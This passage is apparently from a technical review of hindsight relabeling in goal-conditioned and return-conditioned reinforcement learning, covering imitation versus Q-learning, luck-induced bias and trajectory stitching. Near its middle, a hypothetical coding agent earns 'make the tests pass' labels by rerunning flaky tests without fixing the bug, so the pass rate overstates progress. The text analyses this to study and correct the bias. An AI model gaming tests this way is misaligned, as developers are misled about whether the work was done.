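Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks: moving between four rooms, pushing a block, landing a spacecraft, opening a door and turning a valve with a robotic claw. They compared it with a version of Hindsight Experience Replay and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that they ran without relabeling. GCSL generally ended at least as close to the goal as the better of the two. It ended much closer than both on block pushing and the claw task, but slightly farther away than PPO on the door. Its results also varied less across nine choices of network size and training frequency.

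The agent learned much more slowly when a random policy collected all the data than it did with repeated data collection, even though random data is enough under the second theorem if the fit is perfect.

### Imitation and Q-learning on the same tasks

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, tested these five tasks again and got a different ranking. They gave both methods the same limited set of actions and hid the true success signal from both during training. Their Q-learner received its favorable reward only when the relabeled goal was the next state. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

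| Task | Imitation (GCSL) | Q-learning | Q-learning plus imitation of every action | Q-learning plus selective imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four rooms | 78.3 | 86.4 | 82.9 | 96.3 |
| Lunar lander | 50.0 | 50.8 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| Block pushing | 44.7 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Door opening | 19.1 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 88.6 |
| Claw | 16.8 | 20.2 | 16.9 | 27.9 |

All four methods used relabeling. Q-learning averaged 59 percent and imitation 42 percent, but most of that difference comes from the door task. Without it, the averages are 53 and 47 percent. On the lander and claw tasks, the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs.

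The last two columns show the effect of adding imitation to Q-learning. Imitating every relabeled action made results worse on all five tasks, while imitating only selected actions improved them on all five. Relabeled actions are often detours. If the arm wanders around the table before pushing the box to B, imitating every action treats the wandering as a correct demonstration for B. Zhang and Stadie's method, Hindsight Divergence Minimization, uses the Q-function to estimate the distance to the goal before and after each action, and imitates the action only if that distance fell by more than a set amount.

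The two papers disagree about plain Q-learning, and the reason is not obvious. Ghosh and colleagues may have weakened their Q-learner by keeping the commanded goal on only 10 percent of its training steps, close to the level at which Andrychowicz and colleagues saw performance drop. They also gave it a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but that alone can't explain the disagreement, because Zhang and Stadie's Q-learner beat imitation on four of the five tasks with the same rewards.

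The choice of rewards mattered much more on a separate set of robot arm tasks with continuous actions, where Zhang and Stadie found that rewards of −1 and 0 worked but rewards of 0 and 1 could make learning fail completely. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it raises every Q-value by 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.98, and training diverged. Although a good Q-function helps a lot, it is easier to get wrong than a policy trained by imitation. This result supports Ghosh and colleagues' complaint that value learning is delicate.

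### Methods that bring back the commanded goal

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) keeps supervised learning but no longer discards the commanded goal. Its method, GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), trains a network to predict each action's chance of success for a given goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted chance.

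Each attempt trains this network twice. For a relabeled goal, the target for the recorded action is 1. For the commanded goal, the target is a score for how close the attempt ended to that goal. A second network learns from past attempts which states tend to be a few steps apart and produces the score, so nobody has to write a reward function or define distance by hand.

The relabeled half of this training still amounts to imitation. A small penalty, with weight 0.2, lowers the predictions for all actions, but the most common action still gets the highest one. If an action makes up a fraction f of the examples for some state and goal, its best-fitting prediction is f/(f + 0.2). The commanded-goal half instead estimates how likely an action is to end near the goal, which is a rough Q-value. If GCSL-NF beats GCSL, the improvement is therefore evidence for value learning more than for imitation.

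GCSL-NF beat GCSL on most tasks. In a pushing task on a surface one unit wide, GCSL-NF left the puck an average of 0.078 units from its target, compared with 0.306 for GCSL. In navigation around a circular obstacle, the distances were 0.152 for GCSL-NF and 0.341 for GCSL. GCSL did better on one easy task, in which an arm only had to move its gripper to a point.

GCSL-NF also beat a Q-learner with Hindsight Experience Replay on the puck (0.463) and the obstacle (0.299), though not on navigation in open space. These results are weak evidence against Q-learning because the researchers rewarded the Q-learner based on its straight-line distance from the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that distance-based rewards made their own agent fail at all three arm tasks.

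An experiment on the obstacle task tested relabeled and commanded goals separately and together. The agent got stuck with only relabeled goals and improved slowly with only commanded goals. It did best with both. The relabeled goals provided most of the training signal at first, and the commanded goals contributed more as the agent improved.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, started from Q-learning instead. Their method, Goal-Conditioned Hindsight Regularization, also trains the policy to imitate relabeled actions. In addition, it pulls the policy for the commanded goal toward the average of what a slightly older copy of the policy would do for goals the agent passed along the way. This second addition can suggest actions for a goal the agent has never reached from its current state, where imitation has no examples. Averaging over goals harmed the pure imitator, but here the Q-function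 still ranks the actions for the commanded goal.

The table gives success rates in percent for the full method and for SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns Q-values.

| Task | SAC | SAC with relabeling | Goal-Conditioned Hindsight Regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm: reach a point | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Arm: lift a block | 1.8 | 10.8 | 35.4 |
| Arm: push a block | 3.2 | 9.4 | 60.5 |
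| Hand: reach a pose | 0.0 | 17.6 | 75.5 |

With relabeling alone, the agent pushed the block successfully in only 9.4 percent of attempts, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had reported nearly perfect pushing. The result is probably lower because the agent had less training. If so, the table measures how quickly each method learns more than how well it eventually performs. Lei and colleagues also removed each influence in turn and found that the pull toward other goals' actions mattered more than the imitation.

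### Which goals the relabeler chooses

Relabeling trains the agent on the goals it reaches, which may not be the goals that users command. When a simulated arm has to move a box, it rarely touches the box early in training, so the achieved position is usually the one the box started in. From these attempts the agent learns only that the box stays put if nothing moves it. Zhang and Stadie tracked the share of attempts in which the achieved goal changed between start and end, and found that this share often rose before the success rate did.

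When an agent learns from relabeled attempts, its abilities spread outward from what it can already do. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes Hindsight Experience Replay as breadth-first, and notes that it can be slow wherever the agent must pass through a bottleneck. An agent that seldom finds the doorway out of a room gets plenty of practice at reaching points in that room but almost none at reaching the next room. To address this, the researchers add 20 expert demonstrations and relabel those too, since an expert's route to a distant room also shows how to reach every point along the way. Relabeling the demonstrations this way assumes that the expert took roughly the shortest path.

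If an agent begins with a bad habit, relabeling can make it permanent. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues briefly trained agents to move right whatever the goal, then trained them to reach goals all over a flat area. The agents trained with GCSL never recovered, because every trip to the right became a correct demonstration for some point on the right, which made the next such trip more likely. Those trained with GCSL-NF almost returned to normal because that method also recorded that moving right had failed to reach goals on the left.

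A Q-learner with Hindsight Experience Replay, which keeps the commanded goal, also failed to recover in this test. The researchers suggest that failures dominated its rewards. The learner took a random action only once in a thousand steps, so it had little chance to discover that moving left worked better.

In a second test, the commanded goals were all in one room for 20,000 attempts, then all in the diagonally opposite room. GCSL did worst throughout. After the switch, relabeling counted attempts that still ended in the old room as successes at reaching it. GCSL-NF returned to its earlier accuracy.

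The choice of substitute goals also matters in ordinary training. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared goals from later in the same attempt with goals from anywhere in the training history. Only agents trained with goals from later in the same attempt solved the sliding task almost perfectly. An attempt usually did not reach a goal picked at random from the history, so most of the recomputed rewards still indicated failure.

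Some tasks have no single state to copy as the new goal. For example, a user may want a robot to reach a point while saving energy and avoiding an obstacle, and every attempt does this to some degree. In *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) handle such cases by relabeling an attempt with the task it serves best. They draw candidate tasks at random, compute the reward the attempt would have earned on each, and choose the task on which that reward ranks highest against the rewards of recent attempts.

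Picking the task with the highest raw reward for each attempt would not work, because some tasks give higher rewards than others. Suppose a simulated cheetah's attempt scores 80 points for running, where most attempts score 90, and 30 points for flipping, where most score 10. The raw reward is higher for running, but the attempt is a poor example of running and a good example of flipping. If one task always gave higher rewards than the rest, every attempt would be labeled with that task.

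Across five simulated environments, the method reached higher final performance than its baselines, with as little as 20 percent of their interactions. It keeps the original task in the data and trains a Q-function on the recomputed rewards. Because the Q-function learns how much reward each attempt earned, the method doesn't treat the best of a set of poor early attempts as expert behavior, as imitation learning would.

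### What to credit to relabeling and what to value learning

Changing one component at a time is the fairest way to separate the effects of relabeling and value learning. When Andrychowicz and colleagues added relabeling to an unchanged Q-learner, it went from solving no arm tasks to solving three. Relabeling therefore made learning possible when successes were rare. When Zhang and Stadie kept relabeling and replaced imitation with Q-learning, the improvement was large on one task and modest or negligible on the others. Value learning mattered more for deciding which relabeled actions were worth copying and for using the evidence that an attempt had failed.

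These agents respond to their instructions, according to the tests set out at the start. In most of the experiments, the commanded goals were spread widely over the reachable positions, so an agent that ignored its goal could not have ended close to most of them. Even agents trained only by imitation passed this test on the easier tasks. The commanded positions were often new to the agent but usually came from the same range as before, so reaching them shows only modest generalization.

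The experiments are a much weaker test of whether the agents prefer actions that cause the result over actions that merely preceded it, because the simulated physics is mostly predictable. However, Lei and colleagues added random noise to the arm's actions in the pushing task. Methods that relied only on imitating relabeled attempts were highly sensitive to the noise, and the researchers' own method, which has a Q-function, held up best.

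## What happens when luck produced the outcome?

In the mug log, relabeling gave the agent credit for its housemate's work. A model trained on such records copies the actions but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". Researchers have studied this problem most closely in return-conditioned models, where the instruction is a score.

### Asking a model for a high score

Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards from actions. In 2019, Schmidhuber proposed the reverse, training a model to map a desired reward to an action, and named it upside-down reinforcement learning. Paster and colleagues credit the idea to Schmidhuber and to Kumar and colleagues, who published a similar method the same year.

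Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the idea to the kind of neural network used in language models. It labels each step of a recorded attempt with the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If an attempt earns 0, 2 and 3 points, the returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3, and the training sequence is

5, s₁, a₁, 5, s₂, a₂, 3, s₃, a₃.

The model learns to predict each action from everything before it. At run time, a user enters a target score. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received, and the model chooses its next action with the remainder as its target. Users generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum score, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026).

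Decision Transformer has no Q-function, but in early tests it averaged 74.7 on nine datasets of simulated walking and running, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method for learning Q-values from recorded data, averaged 63.9, but Chen and colleagues had copied its scores from an older paper. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on corrected versions of the datasets and also tested a plain two-layer network that received only the current situation and a target score. The table averages their results over the same nine datasets.

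| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating all attempts | 51.8 |
| Imitating the best 10 percent of attempts | 74.0 |
| Two-layer network with a target score | 71.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| CQL | 80.6 |

The small network performed almost as well as the transformer, so most of the performance did not depend on the architecture. Imitating the best tenth of the attempts, without a target score, worked about as well as either. These benchmarks therefore give little evidence that a target score does more than pick out good demonstrations.

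The type of label mattered more on other tasks. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had to complete several jobs, the small network averaged 1.0 when its label was a score and 54.0 when its label was the desired final state.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target. Emmons and colleagues tested how close their network came to this on a walking task, with data from one mediocre policy and one expert. A target of 100 produced a score of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network responded to the target, but only by switching between the two kinds of behavior in its data. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each task, which a user without access to the environment could not do.

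### A gamble that wins half the time

Chance plays almost no part in those tasks. Paster and colleagues built a gambling environment to test its effect, with one decision and three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time and an average of −6 the other half, for an overall average of −2.5. The other gamble averages about −5. A random policy collects the data, choosing each action a third of the time.

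Suppose there are 300 attempts, 100 for each action. The safe action earns 1 in all of its attempts, and the milder gamble earns 1 in 50 of its attempts. The worse gamble never earns exactly 1. Of the 150 records labeled 1, a third therefore show the agent gambling. A perfect imitator with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time and earns, on average,

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

A goal-directed agent would take the safe action and earn 1 every time.

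More data cannot help, because a third of the records labeled 1 would still show the gamble. Paster and colleagues confirmed this on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps made no difference to the return-conditioned model.

Always taking the most probable action would correct the imitator's behavior here. But as in the mug log, it would backfire if the behavior policy had taken the milder gamble more than twice as often as the safe action.

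The underlying problem is that relabeling separates the wins from the losses. Among the records labeled 1, the milder gamble always wins, so they describe a world that does not exist. Paster and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator reliably achieves a target only if

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, label).

In other words, once the history and the action are known, the label must add no information about what the environment will do. In the gambling data, the milder gamble wins 50 percent of the time overall but 100 percent of the time when the label is 1, so this target fails the condition.

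Raising the target can lower the average reward. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1 percent to an action that always gives 10. Suppose the behavior policy takes each action half the time, so its average reward is 5.5. Only the first action ever gives 100, so an imitator with a target of 100 always takes it and averages 1. This is consistent with the guarantee that imitating successes never lowers the success rate, because the chance of getting 100 rises from 0.5 to 1 percent. But getting 100 is the wrong definition of success for someone who cares about the average.

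Rare accidents cause the opposite problem. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same reweighting formula with several totals at once, so that a user can set a target for each, and one of these could be the number of collisions. Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut on 50 of its 100 trips and collides on 5 of those 50, while the other 50 trips are all safe. Because most shortcut trips end safely, 45 of the 95 trips labeled "no collisions" still use the shortcut. A perfect imitator with a target of no collisions would take the shortcut 47 percent of the time, and the collision rate would fall only from 5 to 4.7 percent.

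### When a target score provably works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions under which a perfect imitator comes close to its target:

1. From every starting state, the behavior policy earns exactly the target score with a probability of at least α.
2. At every step, the reward and the next state differ from a fixed function of the situation and action with a probability of at most ε.
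3. The target falls by the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer.

If a task has H steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, the average score then falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

The limit on the imitator's shortfall is useful only when there is very little randomness. For a 10-step task in which one attempt in ten reaches the target score, the limit is 12 points at ε = 0.01, which is more than the highest possible score of 10. At ε = 0.0001, it is 0.12 points. In a fully deterministic world, the imitator is optimal if the target is the best achievable score and that score occurs in the data, but someone still has to know what that score is.

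Their counterexamples show that these conditions matter even when the world is nearly deterministic. In one, the first action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the second gives 1 with a probability of 1 percent and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1, the model always takes the second action and averages 0.01. Lowering the target to 0.99 solves the problem.

In another example, no target score works well. The good action scores 1 with a probability of 99 percent, but the behavior policy chooses it only 1 percent of the time. The bad action scores 1 with a probability of 1 percent, and the behavior policy chooses it the other 99 percent of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the good action is expected to succeed 99 times out of 100, and the bad action 99 times out of 9,900. Good choices are as rare as luck here, so half the successes come from the bad action, and an imitator given a target of 1 averages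 0.5 instead of 0.99. The only other score in the data is 0, which would be a worse target.

Some problems remain even when the environment involves no chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which high scores require the behavior policy to make a long run of unlikely choices. Every lower positive target favors the wrong first action, and the useful targets occur in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) attempts, where H is the number of steps. For a 20-step task, that is fewer than one in ten billion. A method that learns Q-values needs data on only the individual steps, since it can combine parts of different attempts.

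### Labels that leave out the luck

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's score with the average score of similar attempts. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the attempts into clusters. Training rewards it if the cluster helps predict the agent's actions and penalizes it if the cluster helps predict what the environment does next.
2. A second network estimates the average score in each cluster.
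3. A return-conditioned model trains on the recorded actions with these averages as labels.

In the gambling environment, a good clustering groups the attempts by action. Every safe attempt gets the label 1, and every attempt at the milder gamble gets −2.5, including those that won. A target of 1 then selects only the safe action. The same method would fix the mug log. All 80 attempts that left the mug on the counter would get a success rate of 50 percent, and the 20 that put it in the fridge would get 100 percent. A model with a target of 100 percent would put the mug in the fridge every time.

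The paper tested ESPER on gambling, 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to block the right-hand column. Half the Connect Four data came from a player that kept stacking pieces in that column, which worked only if the opponent failed to block it. The table shows each method's best average score, with a maximum of 1 on every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
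| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's gambling result is close to the predicted −0.17, given the variation between runs. Its Connect Four score is less certain, because the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.2 and a smaller return-conditioned network scored 0.24. ESPER beats Decision Transformer whichever of these figures is used. On nearly deterministic walking and running tasks, where there is little luck to remove, the two methods performed similarly overall.

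ESPER depends on predicting the environment, and its adversarial training can be unstable. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER does not account for random rewards and gives the same label to quite different strategies with the same average score, so the model may mix them. They also found an error in an early version of ESPER's proof. The corrected guarantee requires a policy that remembers the whole attempt.

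Yang and colleagues' own method, dichotomy of control, replaces the score with a learned code z that summarizes the rest of the attempt. Training requires the code to carry no information about the next reward or the next state beyond what the history and action already provide:

MI(rₜ ; z | history, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, aₜ) = 0,

where MI is mutual information. The code can therefore describe what the agent will do but not how lucky it will be. A separate network learns the average score for each code. At run time, the program samples many codes, picks the one with the highest predicted average and gives it to the policy. If training satisfies both constraints exactly and the fit is perfect, the predicted average is correct.

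Dichotomy of control was tested on a two-action problem similar to the last gambling example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with 1,000 samples. The return-conditioned model chose the two actions equally often, while dichotomy of control came close to the best possible score at every level of randomness tested. On a slippery grid, the methods performed similarly when only 30 percent of the data came from random actions. When 70 percent did, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, but dichotomy of control still learned a reasonable policy.

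Both remedies estimate an action's average results, counting the failures that followed it as well as the successes. This is close to learning a Q-value. The remedies' success is evidence that relabeled data can support goal-directed behavior when outcomes depend partly on chance, but only with information that ordinary imitation discards.

### Why Hindsight Experience Replay runs red lights

Hindsight Experience Replay learns Q-values and keeps failed attempts labeled with their original goals. It can still go wrong in an environment with random outcomes, because its relabeled goals come only from places the agent reached. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias.

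One test gives the agent a "freeze" action, which moves it to a random location and holds it there for the rest of the attempt. Relabeling then makes that location the goal, so every freeze looks like a success, and the agent trained with Hindsight Experience Replay learned to freeze every time.

The bias can also make a risky route look better than a safe one. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in seven safe steps, or in three steps, the last of which has a 75 percent chance of disabling it. Each step multiplies the value of reaching the goal by 0.825, the discount factor in Schramm and colleagues' grid task. The safe route is worth 0.825⁷ ≈ 0.26, and the risky one 0.25 × 0.825³ ≈ 0.14.

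Now suppose 100 attempts take the risky last step, and the agent stores each original along with eight relabeled copies. The 25 successes add 200 copies with the real goal. The 75 failures add none, because their copies are given the place where the robot stopped as the new goal. Including the originals, 300 records have the real goal, and 225 of them are successes. The apparent success rate is therefore 75 percent instead of 25, so the risky route seems to be worth 0.42 and the agent takes it.

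In a continuous space, a relabeled goal almost never exactly matches a commanded goal, so the copies would not mix in this way. But a neural network generalizes between nearby goals, which can reintroduce the bias.

Schramm and colleagues' correction, USHER, gives less weight to results that the choice of label made more common. In the robot example, every relabeled copy with the real goal shows a success, four times the true rate, so each should count a quarter as much. A second network estimates these ratios. The method also adds some randomly chosen goals, because reweighting can't recover failures missing from the data.

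In a simulated driving task, an agent trained with Hindsight Experience Replay ran a red light, while one trained with USHER waited. In a task where a robot threw a ball and wind blew half the time, USHER succeeded in 75 percent of attempts and Hindsight Experience Replay in 55 percent. The two methods performed equally well on standard robot arm tasks without randomness. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

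According to Schramm and colleagues, an earlier method called ARCHER (2018) multiplies the training losses for relabeled and original goals by two different weights. Fixed weights are unlikely to remove the bias everywhere, because its size depends on how risky each action is.

### When this matters for language models

A language model that only writes text faces no luck of this kind on a given prompt, but luck can still matter when it is given new prompts. Suppose it guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options and happens to be right. The same answer will always be correct on that question, but if the model learns to guess, it will be right only a quarter of the time on new ones.

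Chance affects language model agents more directly. A tool may time out, a web page may change, and a user in a hurry may accept a poor suggestion. Paster and colleagues list conversation among real tasks that are random, either inherently or because the agent cannot see everything relevant.

A hypothetical coding agent has to get a set of tests to pass. The code contains a timing bug that makes the tests fail 60 percent of the time. In 800 of 1,000 attempts, the agent changes nothing and reruns the tests, which pass 320 times. In the other 200, it fixes the bug and the tests always pass. A relabeler reads the logs and labels all 520 passing attempts "make the tests pass."

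All of these labels are true, but in 62 percent of the records, the agent does nothing useful. A model that imitated these records perfectly would rerun the tests 62 percent of the time and get a pass in 63 percent of attempts overall, up from 52 percent. In 39 percent of those passes, the bug would still be there and the agent would be getting credit for lucky timing, so a developer might mistake the higher pass rate for progress.

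The relabeler could avoid this by describing only what the agent controlled. "Run the tests again" is a correct instruction for the 800 attempts whether the tests passed or failed, and a model can learn to follow it. But the model would then learn nothing from those records about how to make the tests pass.

Averaging reduces the effect of luck while keeping the original goal. A program could run the tests ten times on each attempt's final code and write the instruction "make the tests pass" only if all ten runs passed. Unfixed code would pass all ten runs about once in 10,000 checks. Averaging several independent grades could likewise reduce the luck in a noisy grader's scores, provided the grader doesn't repeat the same mistake.

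Making new attempts would also help if the instruction stayed the same. Each round of imitating the attempts that passed would multiply the odds of fixing the bug by 2.5, so four rounds would raise the share of attempts that fix it from 20 to 91 percent, even with the original one-pass label.

Code is easy to retest because a program can restore it to the same state, but a conversation with a customer happens only once. To tell whether a reply persuaded the customer or the customer had already decided to buy, a relabeler would have to compare many similar conversations, including ones where the same kind of reply failed.

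## Can a model carry out instructions that no training example fulfilled?

Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, a relabeler can only write instructions that some record fulfilled, and users will ask for other things. They may want a familiar type of goal in a new place, such as a mug on a shelf where none was put in the training data. They may want a goal that can be reached only by joining parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. Or they may want a better result than any in the data, such as a higher score. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) distinguishes stitching from reaching unseen goals. In stitching, the starting state and the goal both appear in the training data, though never together, whereas an unseen goal doesn't appear there at all.

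### New goals of a familiar type

Agents trained by imitation can handle new goals well if the rule they have to learn is simple and the data are clean. In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained agents to move a point around a plane, where the best policy is to move toward the goal. Most of the training goals lay on the upper half of a circle, and the test goals lay all around that circle and a second one twice as large.

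An agent that imitated clean expert trajectories generalized well to the new goals, but one that imitated noisy trajectories copied the noise and failed. Among the Q-learning methods, Hindsight Experience Replay overestimated the value of unfamiliar actions and produced odd routes. Conservative Q-Learning with relabeling, which deliberately keeps its value estimates for such actions low, stayed in the upper half when it had only clean expert data. The most consistent method imitated relabeled actions but gave more weight to those that a value function rated highly.

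### Joining two trajectories

Suppose a map has five places. One trajectory goes north from A to B and then north again to D. Another goes east from E to B and then east again to C. A user tells the agent to go from A to C, which takes one step north and one step east.

Relabeling takes each new goal from later in the same trajectory. The first trajectory therefore yields the pairs (A, B), (A, D) and (B, D), and the second yields (E, B), (E, C) and (B, C). Neither yields (A, C), no matter how often the agent repeats them. The formula for the perfect imitator is undefined for that pair, so the training data doesn't determine the network's output there.

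Every training example at A shows a step north, and every example with C as the goal shows a step east. Two simple rules, "from A, go north" and "to reach C, go east", fit these examples equally well. A network that has learned the first rule will reach C, but one that has learned the second will not.

In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) trained ten Decision Transformers on a five-place map of this kind, varying only the random seed. Three reached the goal and seven failed. The three successful models ignored the goal at the starting place, so they would have taken the same step whatever the instruction. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct first step depended on the goal, all ten failed. On a larger map, all ten succeeded when they could ignore the goal and failed when they had to use it.

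A Q-learner can solve the problem by passing a value back through B. If reaching C earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, going east from B has a value of 1 and going north from A has a value of 0.9. A Q-learner could do the same with the box that one attempt pushed to M and another moved from M to G.

For this to work, the learner has to evaluate the step from A with C as the goal, even though the trajectory containing that step never reached C. It can do this if C was the commanded goal or if the relabeler sometimes draws goals from other trajectories. A randomly drawn goal is less risky for a Q-learner than for an imitator, because the Q-learner can give an unhelpful step a low value, while the imitator would copy it as if it were correct.

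### Why more data does not fill the gap

Ghugare and colleagues connect joining to combinatorial generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose several policies collected the data. Their average policy visits each place as often as they do overall, but it can reach different goals from a given place because it can switch between their routes. On the map, the average policy goes north from A and then, half the time, turns east at B, so it sometimes gets from A to C, which neither original policy ever does.

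They measure combinatorial generalization by the difference

E[success on pairs from the average policy] − E[success on pairs from the separate policies],

where each pair consists of a starting state and a goal. Relabeled data contain only pairs from the separate policies. The usual guarantees of supervised learning assume that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples, so they don't cover the other pairs even with unlimited data.

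Testing this required new datasets because, in a popular set of maze tasks meant to require joining, most test pairs already appeared together in the training data. In the new versions, each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region of the maze, with a small overlap between regions, and the tests required travel from one region to another. Decision Transformer and the two-layer network of Emmons and colleagues both did poorly. In the mazes where a ball had to reach the goal, ten times more data barely improved Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

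Changing the goals in the data worked better. The researchers grouped nearby states, and half the time they replaced a relabeled goal with a later state from another trajectory that passed near that goal. On the map, this turns the example "from A, go north to reach B" into "from A, go north to reach C". The change improved the two-layer network on five of six mazes. Across ten environments, including some with camera images, the largest improvement was 2.5-fold.

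This goes beyond the usual definition of instruction relabeling, because the trajectory from A never satisfied the instruction to reach C. Relabeling with the new goal assumes that the step would help reach it, which may not be true if a wall separates two states that look close together. Each replacement also joins only two trajectories.

### Later methods for joining

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grouping of nearby states with a model that generates places the average policy could reach. The model's prediction for A builds on its prediction for B, much as a Q-learner passes values back. Half the training goals came from this model and half from ordinary relabeling. The table gives average success rates over four mazes.

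| Method | Success (percent) |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation with ordinary relabeling | 31 |
| Imitation, with added goals from nearby trajectories | 50 |
| Imitation, with generated goals from single trajectories | 37 |
| Imitation, with generated goals that join trajectories | 79 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 35 |
| Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which learns distances between states | 58 |

In the largest maze, success rose from 0 to 54 percent. The gain came from joining, since generating more goals of the kind already in the data hardly helped. If the generated goals are exact and replace all the others, the method is provably equivalent to imitation weighted by the average policy's Q-values. Much of the gain therefore comes from value learning, even though the final policy is trained by imitation.

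The same method helped a simulated robot arm complete tasks with several steps after training only on single steps, such as moving one block or pressing one button. Average success rose from 13 to 52 percent, compared with 44 percent for ordinary imitation of longer recordings.

Learning values does not guarantee joining in practice. Implicit Q-learning barely beat imitation in these mazes, and HIQL, which learns values and chooses intermediate goals, averaged only 30 percent. But in a medium-sized maze with a simulated ant, *MSPR* (2026) reports 93 percent for HIQL and 45 percent for imitation.

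*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) questions whether joining requires passing values back at all. In one experiment, agents practiced moving boxes to an adjacent quarter of a grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A Q-learner was nearly perfect with one box but failed every time with four. It sometimes moved one box ahead of the others, which produced arrangements it had never seen in training.

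In another experiment, some boxes started in the right place during training but none did in the test. Some methods that learned values from complete attempts, without passing value estimates back from later steps to earlier ones, also did well. Using larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance more than switching between the two kinds of value learning did. This does not contradict the earlier finding that larger Decision Transformers failed to join parts of separate attempts, because these agents learned values instead of imitating and collected their own data. The evidence also comes from a small grid world.

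Another approach teaches the network to represent states similarly if one tends to lead to the other, so that an instruction to reach C looks more like an instruction to reach B. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to raise imitation's average success rate from 26 to 35 percent across eight simulated tasks. Success still fell as goals got farther away, and no method reached the far goals in the largest maze. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025) used a related technique on a physical robot that followed instructions such as "put all food items in the bowl", and reports an improvement of more than 40 percent across 13 multi-step tasks.

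A model can also take a Q-value, here an estimated chance of success, as an extra input. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict actions from the state, the goal and this estimate, then gave it the highest value that the data supported. On six ant-maze datasets, a score-based version averaged 53 points, compared with 21 for Decision Transformer and 72 for implicit Q-learning. Ghugare and colleagues had found these older datasets to be poor tests of joining, but Lei, Zhuang and colleagues also report improvements on the newer ones.

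### Asking for a score above any in the data

Reaching a record score may also require combining parts of different games. Suppose one recorded game earns 5 points in its first half and none in its second, while another earns none and then 5. If both games pass through the same position at halftime, a player could follow the first game until halftime and then the second to earn 10 points, though neither recorded game scored above 5. The standard guarantees cover only targets that the behavior policy sometimes achieves. As *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) points out, they therefore don't ensure a better result than the best trajectory in the data.

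Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested what happens beyond that range. In one dataset, following the most common route for the first half of a task led to places from which other trajectories reached the goal. The two-layer network did almost as well as methods that learn values. Decision Transformer failed completely because its input also includes the steps taken so far, and every trajectory that began this way had continued elsewhere. When the researchers added trajectories that made the most common first step a bad one, the two-layer network failed too. Its earlier success had come from defaulting to the behavior policy until it reached a familiar situation, not from the high target.

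Ghugare and colleagues ran a similar test with two keys, each worth one point. Each policy that collected data picked up only one key, and they then asked for a score of 2. Replacing labels across trajectories, as in the mazes, improved the two-layer network's performance.

On ordinary benchmarks, asking for a higher score can make a model unreliable. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried several target scores for the two-layer network on three simulated walking datasets. The network did best with a target of 80 percent of the highest recorded score on one dataset and 100 percent on the other two. The paper then changed the method to keep the model's actions close to the data. With this change, the network matched or beat its best earlier result on all three datasets when asked for an expert's score.

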